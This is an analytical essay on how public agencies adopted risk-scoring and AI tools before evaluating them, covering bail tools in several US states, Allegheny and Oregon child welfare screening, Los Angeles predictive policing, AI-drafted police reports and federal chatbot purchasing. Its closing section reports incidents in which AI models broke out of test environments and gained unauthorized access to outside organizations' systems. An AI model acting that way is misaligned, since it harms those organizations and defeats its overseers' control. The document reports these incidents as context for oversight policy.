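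Utah's House Bill 206, passed in 2020, told judges to choose the least restrictive conditions that would work and to consider what a defendant could afford. Sheriffs and some prosecutors complained that judges were releasing people they should have held, and House Bill 220 repealed most of the law early in 2021. Wenzelburger and König describe this as the repeal of a tool introduced in 2020, followed by a compromise late in 2021 that secured its use under changed rules.

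Utah's law dates from 2020, but its courts had already put the PSA into statewide use on their own authority, so repealing the statute could not easily remove the tool. Court officials held their annual review of the PSA as usual in 2021, and in 2024 researchers still counted Utah among the states that used it statewide. Adopting a tool without a legislative vote had let courts avoid public debate at first, and in Utah it also helped protect the tool once the public debate began.

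### Politics before evidence

In a 2021 study of three states that halted or heavily restricted their tools, König and Wenzelburger concluded that politicization played the central role and that the tools' technical properties and performance mattered less. The three states are almost certainly Iowa, Idaho and Alaska, because the pair's 2022 article lists only those states and Utah as having stopped or repealed tools, and Utah's repeal came too late for the 2021 study.

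In their account, once a tool passes from court administrators to governors and legislators, opponents publicly link it to secrecy, unfairness and danger, and politicians find it safer to keep the old system. The 2022 article adds that this is because opponents can blame whoever introduced the tool if a person released on its advice commits a terrible crime.

Cash bail also releases dangerous people if they can pay, but a legislator who leaves it in place has made no new decision for anyone to attack. If a county releases 100 people flagged for violence, roughly eight violent arrests will follow, and any of them could become a campaign advertisement. If the county jails all 100 instead, nobody will learn which 92 or so would not have been arrested for violence.

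Iowa and Alaska fit this account well. In both states, legislators acted before researchers had solid findings on the local tool, so its performance could not have decided the matter. Worthan's two objections were secrecy and danger, and the Alaskan negotiators made a point of telling the public that the score no longer counted. Idaho fits less neatly, because its 2019 law opened the tools to inspection but still let courts use them.

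All three states in the study had restricted their tools, so it can't show how often a tool survives a political fight, as Utah's did. Iowa also suggests that evidence might have mattered, because a conservative group lobbying a Republican governor to keep the PSA had none to show her staff. The trial in Dane County eventually found no measurable effect, so results from Iowa might not have helped, but a full trial would at least have given the legislature results to debate as well as the software itself.

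### California's opposite opponents

In August 2018, Governor Jerry Brown signed Senate Bill 10, which would have made California the first state to replace cash bail entirely with risk assessment. Most people arrested for misdemeanors would have been released within 12 hours without a risk assessment. Staff would have assessed nearly everyone else. Low-risk defendants would have been released, and local rules would have determined whether medium-risk defendants were. High-risk defendants would have stayed in jail until they saw a judge, who could order them held until trial.

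The law would have put California's bail companies out of business. They collected enough signatures to force a referendum, which suspended the law before it could take effect in October 2019. The referendum went on the ballot in November 2020 as Proposition 25, with a "yes" vote to keep the law and a "no" vote to repeal it.

The bail companies argued that the law would replace a defendant's right to bail with a computer's guess and would cost taxpayers money. Their industry's survival was at stake. John Arnold, whose foundation had created the PSA, also had an interest in the outcome and was a major donor to the "yes" campaign.

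Police groups opposed the law because they expected it to release too many people. They also doubted that a risk score could replace a bondsman, who has a reason to look for a defendant who disappears.

The ACLU of Southern California and Human Rights Watch opposed the bill because they expected it to jail too many people. They also objected that risk scores would carry racial bias from police and court records into release decisions. The ACLU's California affiliates had sponsored an early version of the bill but turned against it in 2018, when amendments widened judges' power to detain. By the time of the vote, the Pretrial Justice Institute had also turned against risk assessment tools.

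Daniel, the invented defendant with PSA scores of 5 and 5, shows how all these groups could oppose the same law. Under cash bail, he goes home if he can pay. If his county's rules under Senate Bill 10 had classed him as high risk, a bondsman would have lost a customer, and the civil rights groups would have pointed out that a judge could now hold him with no option to pay for his release, partly because of an unproven theft charge. If the rules had classed him as medium risk and released him, the police groups would have pointed to his two missed court dates and asked who would find him.

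Proposition 25 lost, with 56.4% voting "no." The result doesn't show whether voters opposed risk scores, because the ballot offered no way to reject both the scores and cash bail. Some people voted "no" because they thought the law too lenient, and others because they thought it too harsh.

California therefore kept both cash bail, with schedules that vary by county, and risk scores. In August 2019, while the referendum was pending, the state's courts had approved money for 16 pilot projects on pretrial release, according to the Judicial Council of California (2025). These pilots did not depend on the statute that the referendum later struck down. On November 13, 2020, ten days after the vote, the Council received a report recommending how to use risk assessment tools.

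The pilot courts included Los Angeles, Sacramento and Alameda as well as small counties such as Modoc and Tuolumne. Tuolumne is the clearest case of a county that kept using its tool. It was still publishing local success rates for each PSA score in 2024. Senate Bill 36, the 2019 law on validating risk assessment tools, continued to apply to any pretrial agency that used one. The pilots have since led to a permanent program, and the Judicial Council of California (2026) reports that courts monitored more people on release between July 2024 and June 2025 than in the year before.

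The biggest change to cash bail since the vote has come from the California Supreme Court. In *In re Humphrey* (2021), the court held that judges may not jail people solely because they can't afford bail and must consider what a defendant can pay, which a judge can do without a risk score.

### Illinois made the charge decide

Illinois ended cash bail on September 18, 2023, after its supreme court upheld the Pretrial Fairness Act. The law is the closest thing to a test of what Proposition 25's opponents on the left wanted, because it abolishes cash bail without replacing it with a risk score.

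Judges must presume that a defendant will be released. A prosecutor who wants someone held must file a petition and prove by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would be enough, and the charge or circumstances must be among those listed in the statute. This is close to the plan Robinson and Koepke set out for civil rights groups in 2019.

The Illinois law still lets judges use a regularly validated tool as an aid in choosing conditions of release, such as check-ins or electronic monitoring, but they may not deny release on the basis of a score alone. The defense is entitled to see how the tool calculates the score and can challenge the tool's validity. These rules include several of the safeguards that the 119 organizations had asked for in 2018.

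If Daniel's theft were a misdemeanor, an Illinois judge could not hold him at the first hearing, whatever his scores, though they might affect how often he had to check in. In New Orleans, the same scores would lead to a detention hearing. A score's accuracy and any bias in it matter less in Illinois because the legislature has already made the main decision by choosing which charges allow detention.

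A list of charges also has faults, because it treats everyone accused of the same offense alike at the first step, and prosecutors choose the charge. But legislators vote on the list in public, which they don't do for most counties' decision frameworks.

### Tighter bail laws and the scores that remain

Other states have gone the opposite way since 2023. In 2024 Georgia added about 30 offenses, some of them misdemeanors, to the list of those for which judges must require money or property as bail. In November 2025 Texas voters approved a constitutional amendment that requires judges to deny bail for certain violent felonies when prosecutors prove that no less restrictive measure would be enough.

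North Carolina restricted release that year after a killing on a train in Charlotte. Police charged a man whom a magistrate had released months earlier on a written promise to return to court. The legislature abolished the written promise and required stricter conditions for violent charges. Charlotte is in Mecklenburg County, one of the Arnold Foundation's early success stories. An average improvement in a county's figures does little to protect its release policies from the reaction to a single case like this, which is the danger König and Wenzelburger describe.

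The federal government has also changed its position on money bail. In 2017 the Pretrial Integrity and Safety Act would have paid states to replace it with risk assessment. On August 25, 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to list states and localities that had largely eliminated cash bail for crimes that threaten public safety, and told agencies to identify federal funds they could withhold from them. A second order targeted the bail system in Washington, D.C., which reformers had held up as a model for years.

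These measures target release without money bail, not risk scores, so they have little effect on a county that uses the PSA alongside cash bail. Risk assessment tools have continued to spread in some places, including New Mexico.

Iowa has gone furthest in replacing risk scores with scheduled bail amounts. On June 2, 2026, Reynolds signed the Iowa Legislature's *Senate File 2399* (2026), which makes the state's bond schedule the minimum for bail. The Iowa Governor's Office (2026) announced that the law "requires magistrates to set bail at the scheduled amount," but the text lets a magistrate go below the schedule with a written justification, as Iowa Public Radio (2026) reported.

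The law also limits release on recognizance to people charged with nonviolent, nondrug misdemeanors of the two lower grades. If Daniel's theft were a serious misdemeanor, a court could still release him on his promise to appear. If it were a felony, the court could not, even if he had the lowest possible risk score.

The schedule will soon cost defendants more. The law requires the state's judicial council to adjust it for inflation since July 2017 and submit the new version by July 2027. If prices have risen by about a third, a $1,000 bond would become roughly $1,330. The amount depends on the offense, regardless of whether the defendant has ever missed court.

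Iowa Department of Corrections staff still score defendants. Under the department's *Pretrial Services* (2026), a policy that took effect on July 17, they fill in an interview form with a "point schedule" and a scoring worksheet. Based on these, they may recommend release on recognizance, supervised release or neither. Supervision has three ordinary levels, ranging from text reminders to two appointments a month. The policy does not mention validating the form or checking its results by race.

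Senate File 2399 requires staff to verify all the information in such an evaluation before a magistrate sees it. The department's policy, issued six weeks later, says only that they should try to verify a defendant's answers with a relative, employer or other reference. If courts enforce the stricter wording, a defendant whose references don't answer the phone could lose the chance of a recommendation. The PSA's developers had avoided that problem by dropping the interview.

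Seven members of the Iowa House introduced *House File 2222*, which would let courts order a risk assessment when an allegation suggests that releasing the defendant may endanger someone. The bail law that Reynolds signed contains no such provision. The 2019 ban applies only to the PSA, so Iowa's judges can't use its score, which is calculated from court records by a published formula, but they can act on a recommendation based on the department's own points.

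## Whether the same sequence occurred with other public-sector tools

Courts could adopt bail scores quickly for reasons that may not apply elsewhere. The leading tool was free, a wealthy foundation promoted it, and judges could consult the scores without a new law. Child welfare agencies and police departments adopted predictive software in the same years, and police have since begun drafting reports with AI. There too, use mostly came before scrutiny, and the clearest exception is in Pennsylvania.

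### Allegheny County planned its evaluation first

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, must investigate every report of child abuse that meets the state's definition. Most reports concern neglect, and for those a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on county records about everyone in the household, including jail, court and earlier child welfare records. Its score, from 1 to 20, reflects the chance that a court will remove a child from home within two years if the county investigates. Race is not an input. If the score is above 17 and the household includes a child of 16 or under, the default is to investigate, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to.

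Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes two years of preparation that included community consultation and an outside ethics review. At the end of 2015, months before any screener saw a score, the county also invited bids to evaluate the tool, according to its *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). Local and national foundations helped pay for the tool, its rollout and its evaluation. The Arnold Foundation had paid for much the same things for the PSA, so relying on one set of funders doesn't by itself delay evaluation.

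The county planned its evaluations early and expected them in 2017, but the main one came out in spring 2019, more than two and a half years after launch. That evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), compared about 31,000 children reported before the launch with about 34,000 reported afterwards. Screeners got better at picking out children whose cases needed further action, but part of the gain faded, and it faded faster for Black children. Screeners may have become slightly worse at choosing which reports to leave alone. The tool was also supposed to make screeners more consistent with one another. Their consistency didn't change significantly, but only 11 screeners had handled enough calls to compare.

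A second evaluation had more favorable results. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), which summarizes further work by the same Stanford researchers, reports that investigations shifted from children with low scores toward those with high scores. It also reports that the racial gap in investigations shrank by 32% and the gap in removals disappeared, but neither change was statistically significant. The "after" period ran from October 2019 to March 2021, which included the first year of the pandemic.

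*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) provides the best evidence on race, though Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan developed the tool, which is a reason for care. Before the tool was introduced, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a neglect report if it involved a Black child. The tool cut that gap by 3.3 points. It also cut the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48%. (The county's summary cited an earlier version of the research, which put the second reduction at 73%.) The effects were concentrated among reports with the highest scores, which the county investigates by default. Similarly, judges' decisions in Kentucky changed little when a score was only advice, and a later rule tied to the score had a much larger effect.

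Other researchers reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), from GroupLens, reports that the tool's recommendations were more racially uneven than workers' decisions. The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. Suppose that screeners without the tool investigate Black families 11 points more often than white ones, that the tool alone would do so 15 points more often, and that screeners using the tool do so 8 points more often. Screeners would then be fairer with the tool than without it, even though its recommendations would be less fair than their decisions. County officials called the comparison with an unsupervised tool "hypothetical," which is a reasonable description, but the comparison still shows how much depends on screeners' freedom to disagree with the tool.

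Grimon and Mills ran a trial that gave child welfare screening workers in a Colorado county access to a similar score for a random share of reports. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, access reduced the number of children hospitalized for injuries. It also narrowed racial gaps, though only 4% of the children in that system were Black. Dane County's trial of the PSA found no comparable benefit.

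Allegheny County still faced a backlash. The Associated Press' *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023) reported that federal civil rights lawyers had taken an interest in the tool after the AP's own investigation, and that several people had filed complaints. The concern was about disability, because the tool had at times used diagnoses such as schizophrenia and records of disability benefits. The county defended these as predictive. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince had checked for differences by race and age, as the county had asked. They hadn't checked for differences by disability, because the evaluation was planned in advance and its planners hadn't thought of that question.

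### Oregon's tool lasted under four years

Oregon modeled its tool on Allegheny's and began rolling it out in October 2018. Oregon's version used only child welfare records and added a statistical correction meant to offset racial bias in them. At the same time, the state was centralizing its hotline, changing how screeners worked and hiring staff. In Oregon DHS's *Safety Along the Life of a Case* (2019), officials conceded that the effect of any one change might be hard to identify. Evaluators of New Jersey's bail reform faced the same difficulty.

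On May 19, 2022, Oregon's child welfare agency told staff to stop using its AI tool at the end of June, according to the Associated Press report *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022). Weeks earlier, an AP investigation of the Allegheny tool had prompted Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon to question the state about racial bias. The agency cited "extensive analysis" and a wish to reduce disparities, but a spokesman wouldn't describe the disparities and said officials had long been considering a change. Hotline workers moved to a decision procedure that many other child welfare agencies use.

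Press coverage probably hastened the withdrawal, but the agency made the decision itself, without an order from a court or legislature. Because the agency didn't explain its findings, another state considering the same bias correction learned little about whether the correction worked.

### Los Angeles and Santa Cruz try to forecast crime

Los Angeles began using two programs in 2011. Operation LASER listed people whom police considered likely to commit violent crimes and identified areas with a lot of gun crime. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, which was promoting pretrial risk assessment at the time, paid for most of LASER with grants of about $900,000. PredPol, a commercial program, marked small boxes on a map where it predicted car thefts and break-ins over the next 12 hours. Like the PSA, it was free, at least at the time of the city's 2019 review.

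LASER scored people much as pretrial tools do. A person got five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, a past handgun arrest and a violent crime on record, plus one for every "quality police contact" in the previous two years. Police stations were supposed to list the 12 highest scorers. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) reports that, of eight police areas visited, two didn't use the points at all and five added people on informal referrals from officers. No document defined a quality contact.

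Both programs had early evaluations by evaluators with a stake in the result. LASER's research partner, which helped design it and received about $413,000 under the grants, credited it with cutting homicides in one area from 36 to 16 in a year. The department later extended LASER to 16 of its 21 areas, and the inspector general knew of no further study.

PredPol's evidence was stronger than anything the PSA had at that stage. In a randomized trial published in 2015, crime was almost twice as likely to occur in the places the software picked as in those crime analysts picked. Patrols sent to the software's places reduced expected crime by 7.4%, twice the reduction from patrols sent to the analysts' places. A 2018 follow-up found no significant change in the share of minority residents among those arrested. But graduate students at UCLA objected that one of the researchers, the anthropologist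 Jeff Brantingham, had helped create PredPol.

A trial in three areas could not show what the software was doing citywide eight years later. The inspector general tried to find out and mostly failed. One tracking system recorded officers in the Harbor area spending 9 hours in PredPol locations in 2018, and the other recorded 373. About 74% of recorded visits in January 2019 lasted less than a minute, so officers were probably driving past. The most visited location, with 458 visits, contained a police facility. For LASER, up to a third of the recorded patrol time came from areas that included police buildings with cars parked outside. The review warned against strong conclusions about crime in either direction.

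The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition had forced the review by campaigning against the programs. After a public meeting in July 2018, the civilian Board of Police Commissioners ordered the inspector general to investigate. The department suspended its database of listed people that August and dropped the list in April 2019, a month after the review. According to Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*, one commissioner asked why the department couldn't pause PredPol too, and Chief Michel Moore answered that ending it would put officers at a disadvantage.

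A year later Moore ended the program anyway. In a memo dated April 15, 2020, reported by BuzzFeed News, he blamed the pandemic's effect on the city's finances and said activists' concerns were not the reason. By his account, neither the favorable trial nor the unfavorable review led to his decision. The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) quotes him on projected costs of "hundreds of thousands of dollars," so the software evidently would not have stayed free.

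Police in Santa Cruz, where PredPol was founded, began piloting the software in 2011. Andy Mills ended its use when he became chief in 2017, and the city council banned predictive policing in June 2020 with his support. The ban binds later chiefs, but officers had already stopped using the software. The Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing* (2020) treats the ordinance as a landmark. New Orleans and Oakland passed restrictions within the next several months, according to NACDL's *Garbage In, Gospel Out*.

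### Laws on AI-drafted police reports came sooner

Axon, which sells Tasers and body cameras, launched Draft One in April 2024. The software uses a language model to draft a police report from body camera audio, and the officer edits and signs it. Many departments already stored their footage with Axon, so they could add Draft One through an existing vendor, much as Wisconsin's corrections staff could extend COMPAS to new uses under one contract.

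The AI report-writing software was sold to police as a way to save time. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) tested it in a randomized trial with 85 patrol officers and 755 reports at a police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, and found that AI assistance made no significant difference to how long a report took. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, ran a three-month trial and decided against buying the product because it hadn't saved as much time as they hoped. Those results appeared within about a year of launch, far sooner than any comparable study of a bail tool, and writing time is much easier to measure than missed court dates. A trial of writing speed can't show whether the drafts are accurate or whether officers catch the errors.

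In September 2024, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told police that it wouldn't accept report narratives written with AI because it was worried about their accuracy. In 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that Draft One didn't keep the model's original draft, so defense lawyers couldn't tell the officer's words from the software's.

Utah's Senate Bill 180, in force since May 2025, requires police reports to disclose any AI-generated content and officers to certify that they have checked it. California's Senate Bill 524, signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, also requires departments to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report, along with a record of who used the software and which footage it drew on. Utah's law took effect about 13 months after the product's launch, whereas COMPAS had been in use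 for 15 years before *Loomis*.

Legislators acted quickly partly because they could require disclosure without knowing whether the software worked, whereas a ban on biased bail scores would have needed an agreed test for bias. Neither law requires departments to measure errors in their drafts, but California's at least requires them to keep the material others would need to do so.

| Tool | First use | First evaluation or review | First binding rule on it | Withdrawal | Who prompted the change |
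|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny screening tool | August 2016 | 2018–19, outside researchers hired before launch | None recorded | None | – |
| Oregon screening tool | October 2018 | Agency's own analysis, details unpublished | None recorded | June 2022 | The agency, after press coverage and a senator's questions |
| LASER list, Los Angeles | September 2011 | 2012, its research partner; 2019, inspector general | None recorded | April 2019 | Activists and police commissioners |
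| PredPol, Los Angeles | 2011 | 2015, trial with a developer involved; 2019, inspector general | None recorded | April 2020 | The police chief, citing cost |
| Predictive policing, Santa Cruz | 2011 | None recorded | June 2020 ban | 2017 | A new police chief |
| Draft One | 2024 | 2024, academic trial | May 2025, Utah | None nationally | Legislators |

### Sixty-one systems that governments stopped

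These few cases were picked for their interest. The widest survey is *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a report from the Data Justice Lab, a British research group. It lists 61 automated systems that governments had paused, canceled or barred. Of these, 33 were in North America, 11 in Europe outside the UK, 10 in the UK, and 7 in Australia and New Zealand. More than half concerned policing and law, and another 12 concerned benefits, mostly fraud detection.

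Most cancellations had several causes, so the counts below add up to more than 61.

| Factor in the decision | Systems |
|---|---|
| Officials' doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Officials' concerns about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
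| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

Doubts about whether a system worked were the most common factor. This is a little surprising, because politicians in Iowa and Alaska acted on bail tools before they had findings on effectiveness. Legal action is a broader category than it sounds, since nine of the 19 cases were city ordinances against facial recognition or predictive policing, passed after years of campaigning.

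Of the 61 systems, 18 were subject to bans or moratoriums that Redden and colleagues classed as pre-emptive, though they suspect that police in some of those places had already tried the technology. Governments stopped 31 of the other 43 (72%) after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. A government review or legal challenge contributed to the decision in 18 of the 31 cases, and 17 of the 31 systems had drawn investigative or critical coverage.

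Stopping a system could take years even when the harm was plain. Australia's "robodebt" program wrongly told thousands of people that they had been overpaid benefits and left them to prove otherwise. It ran for nearly four years despite government reviews and press criticism. Michigan's unemployment agency wrongly accused people of fraud in a similar way between 2013 and 2015. Overseers of both systems could see the problem, so delays continued even after oversight began.

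Los Angeles's two programs are among the survey's 12 detailed case studies, so the survey doesn't independently confirm what happened there. It also describes an exception, in which the German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outside researchers to review PRECOBS, a crime prediction system, during a trial and then decided not to adopt it.

### What the exceptions had in common

The Allegheny and Baden-Württemberg tools and PATTERN, the federal prison score for which Congress required yearly reviews, differed in purpose and results. But a single public body was responsible for each, and someone with authority over the tool had committed to an outside check before anyone knew the outcome. By contrast, neither the foundation nor the counties had to test the PSA's effects.

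Good records also helped. Allegheny could link hotline calls to later foster care records and work out what scores past families would have received, which gave researchers a baseline from before the tool. Los Angeles had a randomized trial but later couldn't establish how long its officers had spent in the places the software chose. Early evidence from a tool's developers could not replace records of what happened once everyone was using it.

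The exceptions were also criticized. Allegheny kept its tool and Baden-Württemberg abandoned its own, which is about what one would hope for if evaluations influence decisions.

### The cases nobody hears about

Failures are easier to find than successes. Redden and colleagues asked experts for examples and searched news stories, government documents and websites, and they acknowledge that their list may be incomplete. Systems that work without problems for ten years rarely make the news, and neither do systems that officials decide not to buy. Oregon's child welfare agency considered three other algorithms that it never built, and this became public because reporters were already asking about a fourth.

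This can distort the apparent order of events as well as the failure rate. Suppose 100 agencies adopt a tool, and half of them test it first. Of the 50 that test, 10 find problems and quietly drop it, 35 keep it without incident, and 5 publicly cancel it. Of the 50 that don't test, 25 publicly cancel it. A researcher who collects public cancellations finds 30 cases, 25 of them (83%) at agencies that skipped the test, and may conclude that agencies nearly always adopt first and check later, when only half of them did.

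The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Allegheny is well documented partly because its officials wanted to be studied, whereas an agency that expects bad results has less reason to hire evaluators or share its data.

This problem affects the record on bail less than it affects the comparison with other sectors, because Mapping Pretrial Injustice counted the places that were using a tool, whether or not anything had gone wrong there. Child welfare and policing have no similar count. Redden and colleagues recommend that every level of government publish a register of its automated systems, as Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York had begun to do. A researcher could then sample tools at random and check whether each was first evaluated before or after its launch.

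## What the sequence predicts for general-purpose AI

One kind of official uses a bail score to answer one question. General-purpose AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can draft a letter, summarize a medical file or write software, and more than a billion people now use it. If the reasons bail tools spread before anyone checked them had little to do with bail, general-purpose AI should be following the same pattern.

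The history of the bail tools suggests five expectations for general-purpose AI. These are inferences, not the findings of a study. They were written at the end of 2026, when much of what happened in 2025 and 2026 was already known, so a match counts for less than it would for a forecast made in 2022. For that reason, it helps to say what would count as a miss.

| Expectation | Basis in the history of bail tools | What would count against it |
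|---|---|---|
| Adopters seldom measure the outcome they wanted | About two-thirds of the jurisdictions studied didn't track the effect on their jails | Agencies compare results with and without AI |
| Rules follow outside disclosure more than suppliers' tests | ProPublica's audit of COMPAS shaped *Loomis* | Regulators act on what developers find themselves |
| First rules require openness and testing, not proof of benefit | Idaho's and California's 2019 laws | A rule that allows use only after proof of benefit |
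| Supporters divide, and opponents with different aims combine | The Pretrial Justice Institute's reversal, Proposition 25 | Both camps stay as they were |
| Repeal ends a mandate, not use | Utah and Alaska | Use stops when the mandate does |

### Chatbots for a dollar

The closest parallel to the free PSA is a set of federal contracts. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, offered agencies ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations, for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). Six days later it offered Anthropic's Claude to all three branches of government for the same price (GSA, 2025). Google charged $0.47 per agency for Gemini. According to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, the government's price list had ChatGPT Enterprise at $191 per user a year, so the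 price for an agency with 1,000 users fell from $191,000 to $1.

OneGov is GSA's program for buying technology for the whole government. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders through it, making AI available to about 3.4 million people, a GSA official said in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). By comparison, the PSA took more than four years to spread from Kentucky to about 40 jurisdictions.

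GSA measures the program by money saved. GSA's *OneGov Saves Taxpayers $1.1 Billion in First Year* gives the early figure. By September 2026, GSA (2026) put the total at about $1.68 billion, of which $1.4 billion came from AI agreements covering roughly 3.5 million employees, or about $400 per employee. GSA doesn't explain how it calculated the savings, but if it compares the promotional price with the old one, the agency with 1,000 users would show a saving of almost $191,000 even if nobody logged in. GSA also credits the program with better performance and less paperwork but gives no figures for either.

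Agencies that report results tend to report speed. An opinion piece in FedScoop argues that shorter processing times and lower costs per transaction measure throughput, not the outcomes AI was meant to deliver. The criticism is fair, since a benefits office that decides claims faster has not shown that it decides them correctly.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found a similar gap in purchasing. Its *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at the Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs departments and the General Services Administration. None of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases, and officials said their policies didn't require it. All four agreed to change those policies. GAO also found that companies had sometimes offered AI to agencies that hadn't drawn up a requirement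 for it, much as the Arnold Foundation had offered counties a risk assessment tool.

The auditors have the same work to do. In its own AI strategy, GAO (2026) rates its progress as "foundational or developing" and plans to have measures of both outputs and outcomes before its 2027 update.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's cheap deals have since become ordinary contracts, or nearly so. OpenAI now gives a 50% discount on usage, with no minimum purchase. Claude moved to a 40% discount on the same basis, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). Google's $0.47 price, however, has been extended twice and now runs to February 28, 2027, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026).

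According to Bot Mutiny's *GSA Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), the renewal requires OpenAI to give GSA data on usage and cost savings, and the two sides will review progress after a year. Through these terms, which the PSA license never had, GSA will learn how much agencies use ChatGPT and what they pay, but not whether the public gets better service.

The first expectation fits the federal government well. It fits less well elsewhere, because researchers have tested some uses of general-purpose AI very quickly, as in a trial of AI-drafted police reports in New Hampshire.

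### The federal memo and its deadline

Federal agencies did have rules when the deals began. In April 2025 the White House budget office (OMB) sent them *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo known as M-25-21, which gave them a year to put safeguards around "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Uses presumed to be high-impact include bail, pretrial release and pretrial detention. The memo doesn't bind state courts, but it puts risk scores and chatbots under the same rules.

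For a high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the AI before deployment, by querying the vendor's service if it can't see the model itself
- write an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who didn't work on the AI must review
- monitor the AI for harm and train the staff who operate it
- provide human oversight, a way to appeal and a way to give feedback

An agency that can't comply must stop using the AI, unless its chief AI officer waives a requirement. Small, short pilots are exempt if that officer approves them.

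This is stricter than anything counties faced when they adopted the PSA, but it is weak on benefits. The impact assessment must state what the agency expects to gain compared with its existing process, but the agency may support this with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis." It can therefore comply by writing a well-argued paragraph about expected benefits, and it doesn't have to check later whether it got them.

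FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies how they had met the April 3, 2026, deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, which include help with reading colonoscopies and breast exams, and had withdrawn four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended anything that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that no one had completed the independent review.

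Five departments neither answered nor posted an update: Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security and Justice. Justice runs PATTERN, the federal prison score. Homeland Security uses Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph people and identify them by biometric matching. Homeland Security had been partly shut down for more than 50 days, but the agencies had known the date for a year. In October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) still found that the department and its immigration enforcement agency fell short of even minimal standards.

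These checks cover paperwork. An agency may test carefully and publish nothing, or fill in nine boxes without learning much.

Other agencies met the deadline by reclassifying their AI. The Energy Department changed two Microsoft Copilot products at one laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempted them. That is reasonable for an office assistant, but it shows how most general-purpose AI escapes the rules. Under the federal *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), agencies need only report consolidated information on certain widely used commercial AI. In August 2026 the government's personnel office said that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026). The Small Business Administration found no high-impact uses. By September its inspector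 general was telling it to classify its AI uses better, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026).

Suppose an agency has a chatbot summarize 1,000 disability claims, and an officer reads each summary before deciding. If the agency concludes that the officer's judgment is the principal basis for the decision, none of the safeguards apply. *Loomis* left judges the same loophole. Under OMB's memo, a use can still be high-impact even with human oversight. But oversight costs money, and an Agriculture Department technology official has called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" after budget cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If officers have no time to read the files, they will decide claims from the summaries alone, however the agency's inventory classifies the tool.

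### Who found the break-ins

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. On July 30, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributed the access to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet.

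While assembling transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, staff found a fourth break-in in runs the first scan had overlooked, Anthropic (2026) wrote. The break-in dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Separately, on August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's tests (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

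European regulators followed when the European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, as Euronews first reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies on December 6 and that formal investigations could open that month.

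This only partly fits the second expectation. The companies published most of the incidents themselves, whereas Northpointe did not check for the disparity ProPublica found when it validated COMPAS. But Anthropic searched because OpenAI had made a public disclosure, and it found the fourth case because METR was going to read the transcripts. Suppliers seem to find more problems when they expect someone else to check.

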